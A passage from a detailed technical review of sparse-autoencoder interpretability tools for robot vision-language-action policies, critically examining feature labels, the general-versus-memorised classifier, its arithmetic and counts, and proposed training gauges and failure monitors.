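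One episode is weak evidence for a label, so the second view, Feature Search, looks up the same feature in the whole dataset, using an index of all strengths that the researchers computed in advance. It returns the timesteps where the feature is strongest, and also ten different episodes ranked by their peak strength. The episode list is useful because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the ten strongest timesteps might all come from a single grasp. The project site shows the peak frame of each of the ten episodes, and clicking on one opens that episode's frames and heatmap.

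The site also has a browser for all 2,048 features of backbone layer 5. Ten LIBERO features, tagged "labeled", have detailed explanations. On other pages, users may have to work out the meaning themselves. This is usually possible, since Swann and colleagues could match 18 of 20 randomly sampled LIBERO features from this layer to an event or a visual state. But most of the 2,048 features are tied to a particular episode or scene. Only 32 are general, according to a classifier the researchers trained, so a user who opens pages at random will rarely see one.

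The per-token view gives each feature a group of rows instead of one. The image tokens come first, then the words of the instruction in order of their peak strength. In an episode about a black pot, the rows for "black" and "pot" rise and fall almost together in all three features that Swann and colleagues discuss. They suggest that one of these features links words for the same object. But the two words are also next to each other, and neighbouring words exchange information inside the network, which could produce the same pattern.

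The rest of the site has videos of steered rollouts, histograms of four statistics on how each feature fires, and a list of questions and answers. In one answer, Swann and colleagues explain why the heatmaps show SAE features instead of the output of principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. They tried it first but could not relate the resulting components to the episode, task, subtask or progress made. They also warn that a feature is not guaranteed to stand for a single concept, so users have to check each one.

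### Four features in one LIBERO episode

A feature's number identifies it only within one SAE, so F128 in the LIBERO dictionary is unrelated to F128 in the DROID dictionary. The four LIBERO features below, all from backbone layer 5, are the ones Swann and colleagues describe in most detail.

Suppose a user opens an episode in which the robot puts a white mug on a plate. Feature F128 (alignment before a grasp) fires first, while the hand is above the mug, and becomes stronger as the mug moves to the centre of the wrist camera's image. F1129 (grasp and place) fires briefly as the gripper takes hold. While the arm carries the mug, F1902 (transport) rises in a nearly straight line. F1129 fires again when the robot puts the mug down, and F445 (task completion) fires as the hand reaches the plate. The labels in parentheses are from Swann and colleagues.

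The best evidence for F1129's label is that the feature switches on twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. These counts fit a feature for grasping and placing, but they also fit one that responds to the gripper closing or opening, whether or not it holds anything. A user could distinguish the two by checking whether the feature switches on when an attempted grasp misses the object. The LIBERO recordings are demonstrations, so they probably contain few misses, and a user is unlikely to find one among the ten strongest episodes.

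The researchers propose that the rising strength of F1902 also encodes how close the object is to its destination. If the arm moves at a steady speed, a feature that tracks time since the grasp would produce much the same line. A user can distinguish the two explanations by comparing a short carry with a long one. A feature that tracks distance to the goal should end at about the same strength in both, whereas one that tracks time should end higher after the long carry.

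There is already some evidence against F128's label, "about to grasp". The feature fires again after a placement if the arm returns to a position straight above the object, even though no grasp follows. "Hand lined up above an object" therefore fits better. The difference matters to someone predicting the robot's next move, because the feature may be on when the robot has finished.

F445 is the least certain of the four features, with a 58 per cent probability of being general according to Swann and colleagues' classifier, compared with about 90 per cent for each of the others. In tasks with two objects it fires mainly at the second placement, so they connect it with the whole task rather than with each part. If the demonstrators always moved the objects in the same order, though, the feature could equally represent the second object or its destination. Episodes in which the order is reversed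 or the second placement fails would help distinguish these possibilities.

F1902's label, "carrying an object to its destination", can also be checked without video. Like the other three features, F1902 fires in more than 99 per cent of the 1,693 LIBERO episodes, so it can be missing from at most 16. One LIBERO task is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and tasks in that suite have about 43 episodes each. F1902 must therefore fire in most of the drawer episodes, even though the robot carries nothing in them. It may fire only weakly there, or the network may represent pulling a drawer as a kind of transport. In either case, the label describes the feature's strongest activations but not all of them. Users can't see this from the site's list of ten episodes, which covers less than 1 per cent of the episodes in which the feature fires.

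### Two features from real robots

DROID is a harder test for a label because its recordings are more varied. F158 has the most onsets per episode of any layer-5 feature in either dataset. Swann and colleagues call it a sub-task checkpoint. It fires when the robot moves from one part of a manipulation to the next, such as when it reaches a grasp position or approaches the goal. In one episode, the robot picks up eight bottles in turn, and F158 has 16 onsets.

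Each of the 16 onsets coincides with a bottle entering the wrist camera's view or with the goal plate becoming visible during a grasp. The onsets could mark two checkpoints for each of the eight bottles, but a simpler label, such as "the next target has come into view", would also explain them. A user could test the two labels on an episode in which the next target stays in the wrist camera's view throughout. The feature should still fire at the transition if it tracks checkpoints, but not if it tracks newly visible targets.

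F586 fires for as long as the gripper holds something thin, such as the edge of a plate, a sugar packet, a utensil handle or a towel. It fires at about half the strength for wider objects such as cans and blocks, so Swann and colleagues think it encodes how far the gripper is open. Someone labeling the feature from only its strongest episodes might have missed this, since those could all show thin objects. The half-strength cases make grip width a plausible interpretation, but the feature could instead respond to the look of thin objects and, more weakly, to any held object.

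### Action Atlas: a map, a search box and a video library

Action Atlas has SAEs for π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. The site also includes ACT, a small policy with 80 million parameters and no language input. Grant and colleagues used ACT as a control and trained no SAEs for it.

A user of the Feature Explorer begins with a map of one layer. Each dot is a feature, and an algorithm called UMAP places similar features close together. A tight cluster is usually meaningful, but the distance between two clusters far apart means little. The user can also search by typing a phrase such as "open the drawer", as on Neuronpedia. A language model called SBERT turns the phrase and the features' written descriptions into vectors, which the tool compares to find features with similar descriptions. The user can then open a single feature to see how it behaves across layers and task suites.

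The search compares the phrase with the feature descriptions, which Grant and colleagues generated automatically, and not with the robot's recorded activity. If a grasping feature is described as "moving left", a search for "grasp" will miss it, even if it fires at every grasp. Dr. VLA starts with a moment in a video and shows the features active at that moment, so a user can find a feature even if its description is wrong, though the description could still mislead someone who reads it.

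Layer Wires is a diagram of each policy's architecture. It shows how information flows through the layers and how many concepts the researchers found in each layer. Another page compares the five policies, including how much each one depends on individual layers. A section on perturbations shows what happens to the robot when the camera image is corrupted in any of 24 ways, including blurring, discolouring and shifting.

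The ablation pages show two videos of the same task side by side, one from the normal policy and one with the features for a concept set to zero, along with the change in success rate. In one example on Grant and colleagues' project page, the instruction is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The normal policy does this in 140 steps. With the features for the concept OPEN set to zero at layer 8, the robot opens the bottom drawer instead, and the attempt counts as a failure after 300 steps. The video shows that the robot can still open a drawer, which isn't clear from the success rate alone, so the features may have more to do with which drawer it chooses or where that drawer is. In a second example, the concept is PUT and the task is to put cream cheese in a bowl. The altered policy still brings the cream cheese to the bowl but drops it in and knocks the bowl over.

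### The size of the collection

In the latest version of their paper, Grant and colleagues report that Action Atlas has more than 520 SAEs, 79 concepts and over 10,000 videos. These videos cover only a small fraction of the study's rollouts. The project page gives older figures of 424 SAEs, more than 82 concepts and more than 308,000 videos.

The number 82 is the concept count for a single policy, X-VLA. The table on the project page also lists 43 concepts for π0.5, 45 each for OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, and 36 for GR00T. Its bottom row gives the total as "82+", which is the largest of these counts with a plus sign added. The later figure of 79 counts each distinct concept name once across all policies. That total can't be smaller than the number of distinct names in any one policy's list, so either X-VLA's list lost or merged at least three names between the two versions, or the earlier table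 counted something other than distinct names.

Users can download SAEs for their own experiments. The data card for X-VLA, *Action Atlas* (2026), lists 48 per-token and 48 mean-pooled SAEs. Users can investigate the conflicting results for mean-pooling on X-VLA by running these SAEs with both write-back methods at several layers. The card for GR00T N1.5, also titled *Action Atlas* (2026), lists 32 per-token SAEs and no mean-pooled ones. Neither release includes the policy's weights, which users have to get from its developer.

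### Loading one's own data

Action Atlas' *Setup & Tutorial* describes a longer process that ends with the site. The user first installs the code together with LIBERO and LeRobot, a Hugging Face library that supplies most of the policies. One command then runs a policy in the simulator and saves its activity. A second command trains the SAEs, a third looks for features specific to certain tasks, and two more run new rollouts with chosen features removed or changed in strength. The same commands work for every supported policy, so switching from X-VLA to SmolVLA mostly means changing one word.

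To view the results, the user starts two programs on their own computer, one that reads the experiment files and one that displays the pages in a web browser. The user sets a path for each policy so the first program can find its files. The tutorial gives these paths for X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T but not for π0.5 or OpenVLA-OFT. It also has no command for producing the feature maps or the written descriptions, so new rollouts may be easier to add than a new searchable dictionary.

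The tutorial's example records only three episodes per run, which is enough to try the commands but probably too few to train a good dictionary. The tutorial also tells users to always train per-token SAEs, although the example policy, X-VLA, did better with mean-pooled ones in the main comparison by Grant and colleagues. Users who follow this instruction cannot examine that difference.

### Stored results and live computation

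Both sites consist almost entirely of stored results. Action Atlas needs three sets of files: the positions of the dots on the maps, the search vectors, and the descriptions. The videos come from online storage. Action Atlas does not need the SAE weights or the recorded activity, so it works on a computer without a powerful graphics card.

| | Stored in advance | Computed when the user asks |
|---|---|---|
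| Dr. VLA site | feature strengths, top episodes, steering videos | selection and display |
| Dr. VLA code | demonstration recordings | policy activity, SAEs, steered rollouts |
| Action Atlas site | maps, descriptions, rollout videos, ablation results | matching of search phrases |
| Action Atlas code | released SAEs | policy activity, new SAEs, ablated and steered rollouts |

Without the SAE weights, the Action Atlas site cannot calculate a feature's strength for new inputs, and it has no equivalent of Neuronpedia's test box. A user cannot upload a picture of their own kitchen to see which features activate, or change "soup" to "milk" in an instruction and compare the two. They also cannot turn a feature up to a strength the researchers did not try, or switch off two concepts together if no such rollout exists.

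This limits how far a user can test a suspicion. In the drawer example, a user might suspect that the OPEN features encode the drawer's height. A good test would use a cabinet with drawers at different heights and compare rollouts with and without the features, but the site can only show the cabinets that Grant and colleagues used. Dr. VLA has the same limit, since its site plays recorded steering videos. For any other feature or task, the user needs the code, the policy and a simulator.

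A tool could be partly live if its site kept the policy and its SAEs on a server. A user could submit a new image and instruction and see the active features, since this takes a single pass through the network. This would help users check labels such as "thin object", because they could submit pictures of thin objects that the gripper isn't holding. Checking labels that describe movement would still require rollouts.

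### Attention viewers

Another kind of tool for π0.5 shows attention, the step by which a transformer's tokens take in information from one another. For an action token $i$, each attention head (one of several units that do this in parallel) computes

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

Here $q_i$ is a vector computed from the action token, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are vectors computed from token $j$, and each vector has $d_h$ entries. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one and determine how much of each $v_j$ the action token receives. An attention viewer displays the weights for the image tokens as a heatmap over the camera picture.

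The web page *What Does Pi0.5 See?* (2026) shows the policy's attention during the LIBERO task of putting alphabet soup into a basket. A user can switch between moments of the episode, attention heads and cameras. The bright area follows the can during the grasp and lies on the basket while the arm carries the can. The user can also step through the ten refinement steps of a single action chunk, as the attention narrows from a scattered pattern to a few objects. In the backbone, attention from the image tokens has a weight of about 1.0 for "basket", 0.61 for "soup" and 0.13 for "the". These values have evidently been rescaled, since raw attention weights cannot add up to more than one.

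The heatmaps come from stored results, as in the two feature tools, but the page also has an explorer that computes new ones for any layer, head and moment. The explorer needs a connection to an analysis server, which users can run themselves with the open-source program VLAExplain.

Attention viewers and feature browsers show different parts of the computation. The attention heatmap shows the weights $a_{ij}$ but not the vectors $v_j$, so a user learns where information comes from but not what it is. Even the location is approximate, because the backbone has already mixed information from other tokens into each image token by the time the action expert receives it. We would also expect the basket to be bright whether the policy measures its position or recognises the task and then moves to a remembered spot, so the policy that missed the moved basket might have produced a very similar heatmap.

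*What Does Pi0.5 See?* also reports that the robot's arm receives little attention although it takes up much of the picture. Its explanation is that the model already gets the arm's position from the joint data, which is plausible, but the heatmaps alone don't establish it. One could test it by removing or falsifying the joint data and checking whether attention moves to the arm.

*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) presents a related method that traces actions back to the visual cues they rely on. In a cup-stacking task, researchers from the universities of Leicester and Birmingham found that the policy relied on the background, textures and shadows in failed attempts, and on relevant cues such as the arm and the gripper in successful ones. The method comes closer to identifying causes than attention weights do, but its results are regions of an image, so it could not represent a feature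 such as F1902, whose strength changes as a movement progresses.

### Newer work and missing policies

Since March 2026, other groups have applied SAEs to more kinds of robot policy. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) selects features by their connection with events in a rollout, and its code is published. It studies OpenVLA and π0.5, both of which Swann and colleagues had already examined. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies SAEs to world-action models, which predict future observations as well as actions. It trains separate SAEs on these models' representations of the current image, the imagined future and the action, and uses the four statistics from Dr. VLA to compare the models with VLAs.

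Dr. VLA and Action Atlas both omit some well-known policies, including the original π0 and the enlarged successor to π0.5 described in *π∗0.6*. Users can't rely on the π0.5 feature pages to understand these policies, because each policy needs its own SAEs and labels. Producing SAEs and labels requires access to the policy's internal layers, so if a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can examine the robot's behaviour but not its features.

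## Sorting features into general and memorised ones

Most features in Dr. VLA's browser respond to only one episode or scene. Such a feature may be easy to describe but not help predict how the policy behaves in another kitchen. Swann and colleagues therefore judge whether a feature is general separately from whether a person can tell what it responds to. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many tasks and scenes, and memorised if it is tied to a single episode, a scene or a narrow variant of a task.

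### How many features a person can interpret

Swann and colleagues drew 20 random features from each of six dictionaries and checked them by hand. They counted a feature as interpretable if its rise and fall consistently matched an identifiable event or visual state. The last column below gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for samples of this size, which are not from their paper and were calculated by Wilson's method.

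| Policy and recordings | Layer | Interpretable | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | backbone 5 | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | backbone 11 | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| π0.5, DROID | backbone 5 | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| π0.5, DROID | backbone 11 | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 8 | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 24 | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| All six | | 95 of 120 | 71–85% |

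The overall figure of 79 per cent is a fairly reliable sampling estimate, but the differences between layers are less certain. Even the largest gap, 18 against 14, could easily be chance. If two layers had equal shares, a gap at least this large would occur with a probability of about 0.24 (Fisher's exact test). Two of the four failures in OpenVLA's layer 8 were features that never fired, and excluding them makes the share there 16 of 18.

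The intervals don't account for errors of judgement. A labeller who sees a curve next to a robot video can often find an event that fits, and the sample has no control to show how often this happens by chance. One possible control is to mix in curves from the wrong episodes and count how many the labeller calls interpretable.

*Beyond Task Success* offers a rough comparison. The researchers inspected 45 features from each of seven policies and marked 13 of those from π0.5 as uncertain, which would leave about 71 per cent with a definite label. They chose the features to cover a wide range of activation patterns, rather than at random. They also marked 14 features of the original π0 as uncertain, but none in the other five policies. Such a sharp difference may be due as much to the labelling as to the policies.

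Memorised features count as interpretable too. If a feature stays on throughout the episodes in one scene and nowhere else, a person can say exactly what it responds to. So 90 per cent of a sample can be interpretable in a layer where, by the count given below, fewer than 2 per cent of features are general. At that rate, a random sample of 20 has only a 27 per cent chance of containing a general feature. The 90 per cent figure therefore measures how readable the dictionary is, and is almost no evidence of whether the policy has learned skills that transfer.

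### Labelling by hand

Swann and colleagues begin separating general from memorised features by looking at the heatmap of a random episode. A row with short, strong peaks at grasps, placements or the appearance of an object suggests a general feature, while a row that stays nearly even through most of the episode, even when the robot's activity changes, suggests a memorised one.

The labellers then look up each candidate feature in the whole dataset. The ten episodes where a general feature activates most strongly should come from several tasks and show similar peaks at the same kind of event. A memorised feature should activate strongly in one or a few episodes and much more weakly in the rest. The labellers also open some of these other episodes to check whether the activation over time matches the pattern they started from.

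A feature receives the final label "general" only if its bursts line up with the same kind of event across the top episodes, the pattern recurs in episodes the labeller had not yet examined, and dataset-wide statistics show that the feature is active in a large part of the data. It is labelled "memorised" only if its activation is sustained, its top episodes come from no more than about two visual scenes, and the statistics show that it is active in a small part of the data. The labellers discard any feature whose search results are ambiguous.

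Many features are ambiguous in this way. DROID feature F322 fires most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in one particular office, but fires more weakly at chess boards in unrelated rooms. It seems to encode both the office and something about chess. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features lie on a spectrum, but the classifier they build from the labels has only two classes.

### Four statistics

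Labelling by hand takes too long for thousands of features, so Swann and colleagues describe each feature with four numbers that a program can calculate from the recorded strengths. *Beyond Task Success* gives the formulas in full. Let $z_{e,t}$ be the feature's strength at timestep $t$ of episode $e$. The feature is active when this strength exceeds a threshold, and an onset is a change from inactive to active. Let $E$ be the set of all episodes and $E^+$ the set in which the feature is active at least once. In episode $e$, it has $o_e$ onsets and is active for $n_e$ of the $T_e$ timesteps. Then

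$$c = \frac{|E^+|}{|E|}, \qquad \bar{o} = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e\in E^+} o_e,$$

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e\in E^+}\max_t z_{e,t}, \qquad \bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e\in E^+}\frac{n_e}{o_e\,T_e}.$$

Episode coverage $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature fires. The mean onset count $\bar{o}$ is how often it switches on in an episode, and the mean peak $\bar{a}$ is how strong it gets. Relative run length $\bar{\ell}$ is the typical length of one activation as a fraction of the episode. In an episode of 160 timesteps, a feature that is on for 8 timesteps at a grasp and 8 at the placement has two onsets and a relative run length of 16 / (2 × 160) = 0.05. A feature that stays on from start to finish has one onset and a relative run length of 1.

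The last three statistics average only over episodes in which the feature fires. The mean onset count is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 for any feature that fires exactly once in each of those episodes, whether it fires in one episode or in all of them.

### The classifier

The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up the four statistics with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability:

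$$u = w_0 + w_o\,\bar{o} + w_c\,c + w_a\,\bar{a} + w_\ell\,\bar{\ell}, \qquad P(\text{general}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If the sum is positive, the probability is above one half and the feature is labelled "general". Swann and colleagues fitted one classifier for LIBERO and one for DROID, each on 15 general and 15 memorised features from a single layer. They then applied each classifier to all layers, and also used the LIBERO classifier for OpenVLA.

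| Weight | LIBERO | DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ($w_0$) | −4.20 | −1.78 |
| Onset count ($w_o$) | 1.89 | 0.74 |
| Episode coverage ($w_c$) | 1.80 | 2.36 |
| Mean peak ($w_a$) | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Relative run length ($w_\ell$) | −0.36 | −1.04 |

On LIBERO, the onset count can move the score much further than coverage can, because it can rise well above 2 while coverage cannot change by more than 1. Swann and colleagues interpret the LIBERO weights as showing that the two contribute almost equally, but that would hold only if both varied by similar amounts. On DROID, the weight on coverage is more than three times the weight on onsets. They attribute this to the variety of the data, since a feature that recurs across 1,545 different tasks is unlikely to belong to one scene.

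The researchers tested each classifier by fitting it on 29 of its 30 features and predicting the one left out, repeating this for every feature. The LIBERO classifier got all 30 right and the DROID classifier got 29. But these were easy cases, because the labellers had removed the ambiguous features. The labellers had also looked at onset counts, coverage and strength when assigning the labels, so the classifiers partly recover a rule the labellers were already following.

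### A feature for the robot's starting position

Feature F1939, from backbone layer 5 on LIBERO, is an example that Swann and colleagues give of their own classifier failing. It fires only in the first 20 timesteps of an episode, in many different tasks and scenes. They think it encodes the "home" position from which the arm starts. Its coverage is 0.732, its onset count 1.00, its mean peak 0.037 and its run length 0.127. The sum is

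$$-4.20 + 1.89(1.00) + 1.80(0.732) + 0.52(0.037) - 0.36(0.127) \approx -1.02,$$

which gives a probability of 0.27. The classifier calls F1939 memorised, although it fires in almost three quarters of all episodes.

Higher coverage would not have helped. For a feature with one onset per episode, the constant and the onset term add up to −2.31, and full coverage adds only 1.80. The total of −0.51 corresponds to a probability of 0.38. To reach 0.5, the feature would need a mean peak of at least 0.98. The SAE scales every snapshot to length one, so a feature that strong would make up almost the whole snapshot. A LIBERO feature that fires once per episode can therefore hardly ever count as general, however many tasks it appears in. F1939 would pass if it switched on a second time in just over half of its episodes, even if its meaning were no broader.

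The same arithmetic helps to explain the scores of the four LIBERO features discussed earlier. F1129, for grasping and placing, has a probability of 0.91. With coverage near 1, this implies about 2.5 onsets per episode, which fits a feature that fires twice for one object and four times for two. F445, for task completion, scores 0.58, which implies about 1.4 onsets. A task is completed once, so a perfect completion feature would fire once in every episode and the classifier would label it memorised. F445 seems to pass because it also responds, more weakly, to some earlier placements.

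F1939's label may need correcting too. Swann and colleagues describe the home position as common to all LIBERO environments, so it is odd that the feature is missing from 27 per cent of episodes. Of the 1,693 episodes, 454 belong to the Object suite. The other 1,239 make up 73.2 per cent, which matches the share of episodes in which F1939 fires. This could be a coincidence, or F1939 could fire in every episode of the other three suites and never in the single base scene that all Object tasks share. In that case the feature would depend on the scene as well as the arm's position. Checking its strength in a few Object episodes would show which explanation is right.

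### A feature for lids

The second example is F1381, from layer 5 on DROID. According to Swann and colleagues, it fires when the robot grasps a metal, glass, plastic or paper lid in any room. Of the 2,000 sampled episodes, 135 have "lid" in the instruction, and the feature fires in 116 of them. It also fires in 336 other episodes, some of which involve lids without naming them, such as one where the instruction is to move a pot and open it.

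Its coverage is therefore 0.226. With an onset count of 1.00, a mean peak of 0.065 and a run length of 0.990, the DROID classifier gives

$$-1.78 + 0.74(1.00) + 2.36(0.226) + 0.35(0.065) - 1.04(0.990) \approx -1.51,$$

or a probability of 0.18. Once-per-episode features are not hopeless on DROID, where a brief one can pass if it appears in a little under half of the episodes. But F1381 stays on so long that it would need a coverage of 0.87, and most household recordings contain no lid. The classifier measures how common an event is in the data, whereas generality should depend on whether the feature responds to the event wherever it occurs. Swann and colleagues suggest adjusting coverage for the variety of the dataset, or adding a statistic for consistency across scenes.

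The run length also casts doubt on the label "lid grasp". A value of 0.990 means the feature is on for almost the entire episode, including the time before the robot touches anything, so "a lid is in view" or "the task involves a lid" fits better. An episode in which the robot moves something else while a lid lies untouched on the table would help to distinguish these two labels. With either label, F1381 would still be general across lids and rooms, but it would represent an object or a task rather than a movement.

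Both examples also seem inconsistent with the published threshold. Swann and colleagues count an onset when the strength passes 0.1, yet F1939 and F1381 have mean peaks below 0.1 and exactly one onset per active episode. At least one of these statistics must use another threshold or scale. The choice matters because a lower threshold includes weak activations and so raises coverage.

### The counts

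The classifiers give the following totals. Features that never fire are left out.

| Policy and recordings | Layers | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | backbone 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 1.57% |
| | backbone 0, 5, 11 and 17 | 7,175 | 188 | 2.62% |
| π0.5, DROID | backbone 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 5.08% |
| | backbone 0, 5, 11 and 17 | 6,649 | 719 | 10.81% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 0.45% |
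| | 0, 8, 16, 24 and 31 | 9,389 | 42 | 0.45% |

The paper and the project page both label the rows that cover several layers "avg", but the figures in them must be totals, since no single dictionary has more than 2,048 features. The average for π0.5 on LIBERO would be about 1,794 working features per layer, 47 of them general.

Subtracting layer 5 from these totals shows that 3.0 per cent of LIBERO features and 13.4 per cent of DROID features in the other three backbone layers are classed as general. That is about twice layer 5's share for LIBERO and more than two and a half times its share for DROID. This is odd because layer 5 is one of the two layers where Swann and colleagues found the clearest features by eye. The other layers may contain more general features that are harder to read. Or the boundary may not suit layers with different typical strengths and run lengths, since Swann and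 colleagues fitted it on one layer and applied it to the rest without rescaling. Labelling a few dozen features by hand in layers 0 and 17 would help to decide between these explanations.

The small counts are also sensitive to rare errors. The LIBERO classifier made no mistakes on its 15 memorised examples, but with so small a sample, the true error rate for memorised features could be as high as 18 per cent. If it were only 1 per cent, about 20 of the roughly 2,000 memorised features in layer 5 would be misclassified as general, compared with a published count of 32 general features. The errors on F1939 and F1381 are in the opposite direction, and Swann and colleagues think that they undercount general features overall. Errors of either kind on this scale would not change the finding that most features are narrow, but they might change the exact count of 32.

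*Beyond Task Success* shows how much the share of memorised features can depend on the method. The researchers trained new SAEs on late layers, labelled 222 LIBERO features from seven policies by hand, and fitted a classifier with three added statistics about future states and actions. In cross-validation, the classifier matched 90.5 per cent of the hand labels. It splits general features into "reactive" features, which respond to the present situation, and "predictive" features, which anticipate what comes next. For π0.5's processing of the current images on LIBERO, it classed 64.1 per cent of features as memorised, 34.7 per cent as reactive and 1.2 per cent as predictive. The corresponding share of memorised features in Swann and colleagues' layer 5 is 98.4 per cent.

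The two studies use different layers, dictionaries, labels and classifiers, so neither figure refutes the other. One likely reason for the gap is that the newer classifier gives little weight to the onset count, which makes it more likely to class features that fire once as general. The newer study describes its labels as weak, probabilistic annotations, and a share of memorised features can be interpreted only alongside the procedure that produced it.

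### Memorised by the policy or by the autoencoder

"Memorised" suggests that the policy has stored a particular demonstration. The four statistics show only that a feature fires in few episodes, and the SAE itself could cause some of that. There are 2,012 memorised features and 1,693 episodes in layer 5 on LIBERO, and 1,942 memorised features and 2,000 episodes on DROID. Neighbouring snapshots within an episode are nearly identical, so an SAE with about as many features as episodes can lower its error by using a feature or two for each room or camera view. It might do this even if the policy had memorised nothing and only represented what its cameras showed.

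One control would be to train an SAE on the same recordings as processed by a network that was not trained on robot data, then apply the same classifier. If 98 per cent of that SAE's features were also classed as memorised, the figure would mainly reflect the recordings. Swann and colleagues have already trained a suitable SAE on the plain SigLIP image encoder, but they show its heatmap for one episode and give no count of memorised features. DROID allows another test, because π0.5 was trained on about 75,000 episodes and the SAE on only 2,000. Running the SAE on the other episodes would show whether its narrow features correspond to anything outside the sample. Showing that the robot replays a stored movement requires interventions, such as injecting activity from another episode.

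### Diverse data and knowledge insulation

Swann and colleagues find that the share of general features rises from LIBERO-Goal to the full LIBERO collection and again to DROID, which they call a "clear and definitive pattern". They conclude that larger and more varied fine-tuning data produce more general features. This is plausible, but each step also changes something besides the data.

The comparison between LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO also changes the network, from OpenVLA to π0.5. It's also unclear which OpenVLA checkpoint the researchers studied. Their model description names one fine-tuned on the Spatial suite, but their data description and tables refer to Goal, and they state that the recordings match the fine-tuning. If they used the Spatial checkpoint, they recorded it on tasks outside its fine-tuning data, which may partly explain the low count.

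The LIBERO and DROID analyses use the same network design but different classifiers. F1939's four numbers give it a 0.64 probability of being general under the DROID formula and 0.27 under the LIBERO formula, so the same behaviour counts as general on one dataset and memorised on the other. Some of the rise from 1.57 to 5.08 per cent may come from DROID's more lenient boundary. Applying both classifiers to both dictionaries would show how much of the difference remains, without new recordings. A cleaner test of diversity would be to fine-tune the same network on DROID subsets of equal size, some with many tasks and some with few.

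The other claim concerns knowledge insulation, a way of fine-tuning that prevents the action expert's training errors from altering the backbone. Its purpose is to preserve what the backbone learned before. Swann and colleagues compared checkpoints of π0.5 during ordinary fine-tuning on DROID with a model fine-tuned under insulation. They report the median probability of "general" over all features in layer 5:

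| Model | Median |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10,000 steps | 0.190 |
| Ordinary, 30,000 steps | 0.181 |
| Ordinary, 60,000 steps | 0.179 |
| Ordinary, 90,000 steps | 0.181 |
| With knowledge insulation | 0.206 |

Nearly all of the decline happens before 30,000 steps, and the last value is slightly higher than the one before. The insulated model scores highest, but the gap is small. In the DROID formula, going from 0.181 to 0.206 requires coverage to rise by about seven percentage points, with everything else equal. The median also describes typical narrow features, so a model could gain a hundred general ones without moving it much. A DROID feature that fires in hardly any episodes, once in each and for half the episode, scores 0.17. The share of features scoring above 0.5 would be more informative.

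The comparison also lacks an estimate of noise. Each checkpoint needs its own SAE, whose features depend partly on its random seed. Swann and colleagues retrained SAEs on LIBERO from several seeds. If the median varied by 0.02 among those SAEs, the difference between 0.181 and 0.206 would mean little. In the body of the paper, they write that the results "weakly suggest" a link between these statistics and generality, and they ask for a more rigorous evaluation. In the abstract, they omit this caution and present the effect of insulation as an observation.

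Insulation alone evidently does not prevent narrow features. Physical Intelligence used it for both released versions of π0.5, including the LIBERO version, in which 98.4 per cent of layer-5 features are memorised.

### A training gauge and a run-time monitor

Swann and colleagues propose two uses for the classification but test neither. Engineers could track the statistics during fine-tuning and stop training, or change the mix of data, when features become narrower. This needs only stored recordings, while measuring generalisation directly takes many rollouts in unfamiliar scenes.

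The gauge would be useful only if it predicted success in such scenes, and nobody has tested whether it does. Results on familiar tasks do not suggest a simple relation. In *Beyond Task Success*, π0.5 completed 96.6 per cent of LIBERO tasks and X-VLA completed 95.8 per cent, but the share of features for the current images that were memorised was 64.1 per cent in π0.5 and 99.4 per cent in X-VLA. A narrow policy can do well on the tasks it trained on, so these results don't rule out a link between memorised features and poor generalisation. A proper test would measure the features of a series of checkpoints, then run each checkpoint with moved objects and new backgrounds.

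The second proposal is a monitor that runs alongside the robot and alerts the user when the policy relies on a memorised trajectory instead of general features. The monitor would have to compare the balance of general and memorised features with what is normal at the same stage of a successful attempt, because memorised features are active even when a rollout goes perfectly. The LIBERO dictionary for layer 5 has only 32 general features, so whenever the maximum of 100 features are active, at least 68 are memorised. The classifier's errors would also affect the monitor. For example, the lid feature would count towards an alarm each time a lid came into view.

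In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin and colleagues used SAE feature strengths to predict whether a rollout would succeed, with a score of 0.794, compared with 0.976 when they used the raw activity. If the goal is only to warn of failure, a monitor that reads the raw activity may therefore work better. The reason to use SAE features would be to show the user what has gone wrong.

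*Beyond Task Success* tested something closer to the proposal by predicting the outcomes of episodes from summaries of their SAE features, fitting the predictor on some tasks and testing it on others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding the statistics on predictive features improved the prediction by 0.112 when they came from the part of the network that represents actions. Adding those from the representation of the current images made it slightly worse, by 0.028. These summaries cover whole episodes, so the prediction comes after the robot has finished. A monitor would have to warn someone early enough to stop the arm, for instance before a policy that has learned one basket position drops the soup on the floor.

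## Naming features by concept and by event

Swann and colleagues named features by watching video, which is slow even for one dictionary. Action Atlas has more than 520 dictionaries, far too many to label this way. Researchers have tried three alternatives. Grant and colleagues compare a feature's strength in tasks that do and do not involve a concept. Jin and colleagues look for features that change at recurring events in the robot's movement. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, translate the policy's own neurons into words without using an SAE.

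### The contrast score in Action Atlas

Grant and colleagues begin with a list of concepts, such as OPEN and PUT. For each concept they take 100 to 200 episodes and record the highest strength a feature reaches in each one. They then calculate Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and multiply it by how often the feature is active:

$$s = d\,q, \qquad d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma}.$$

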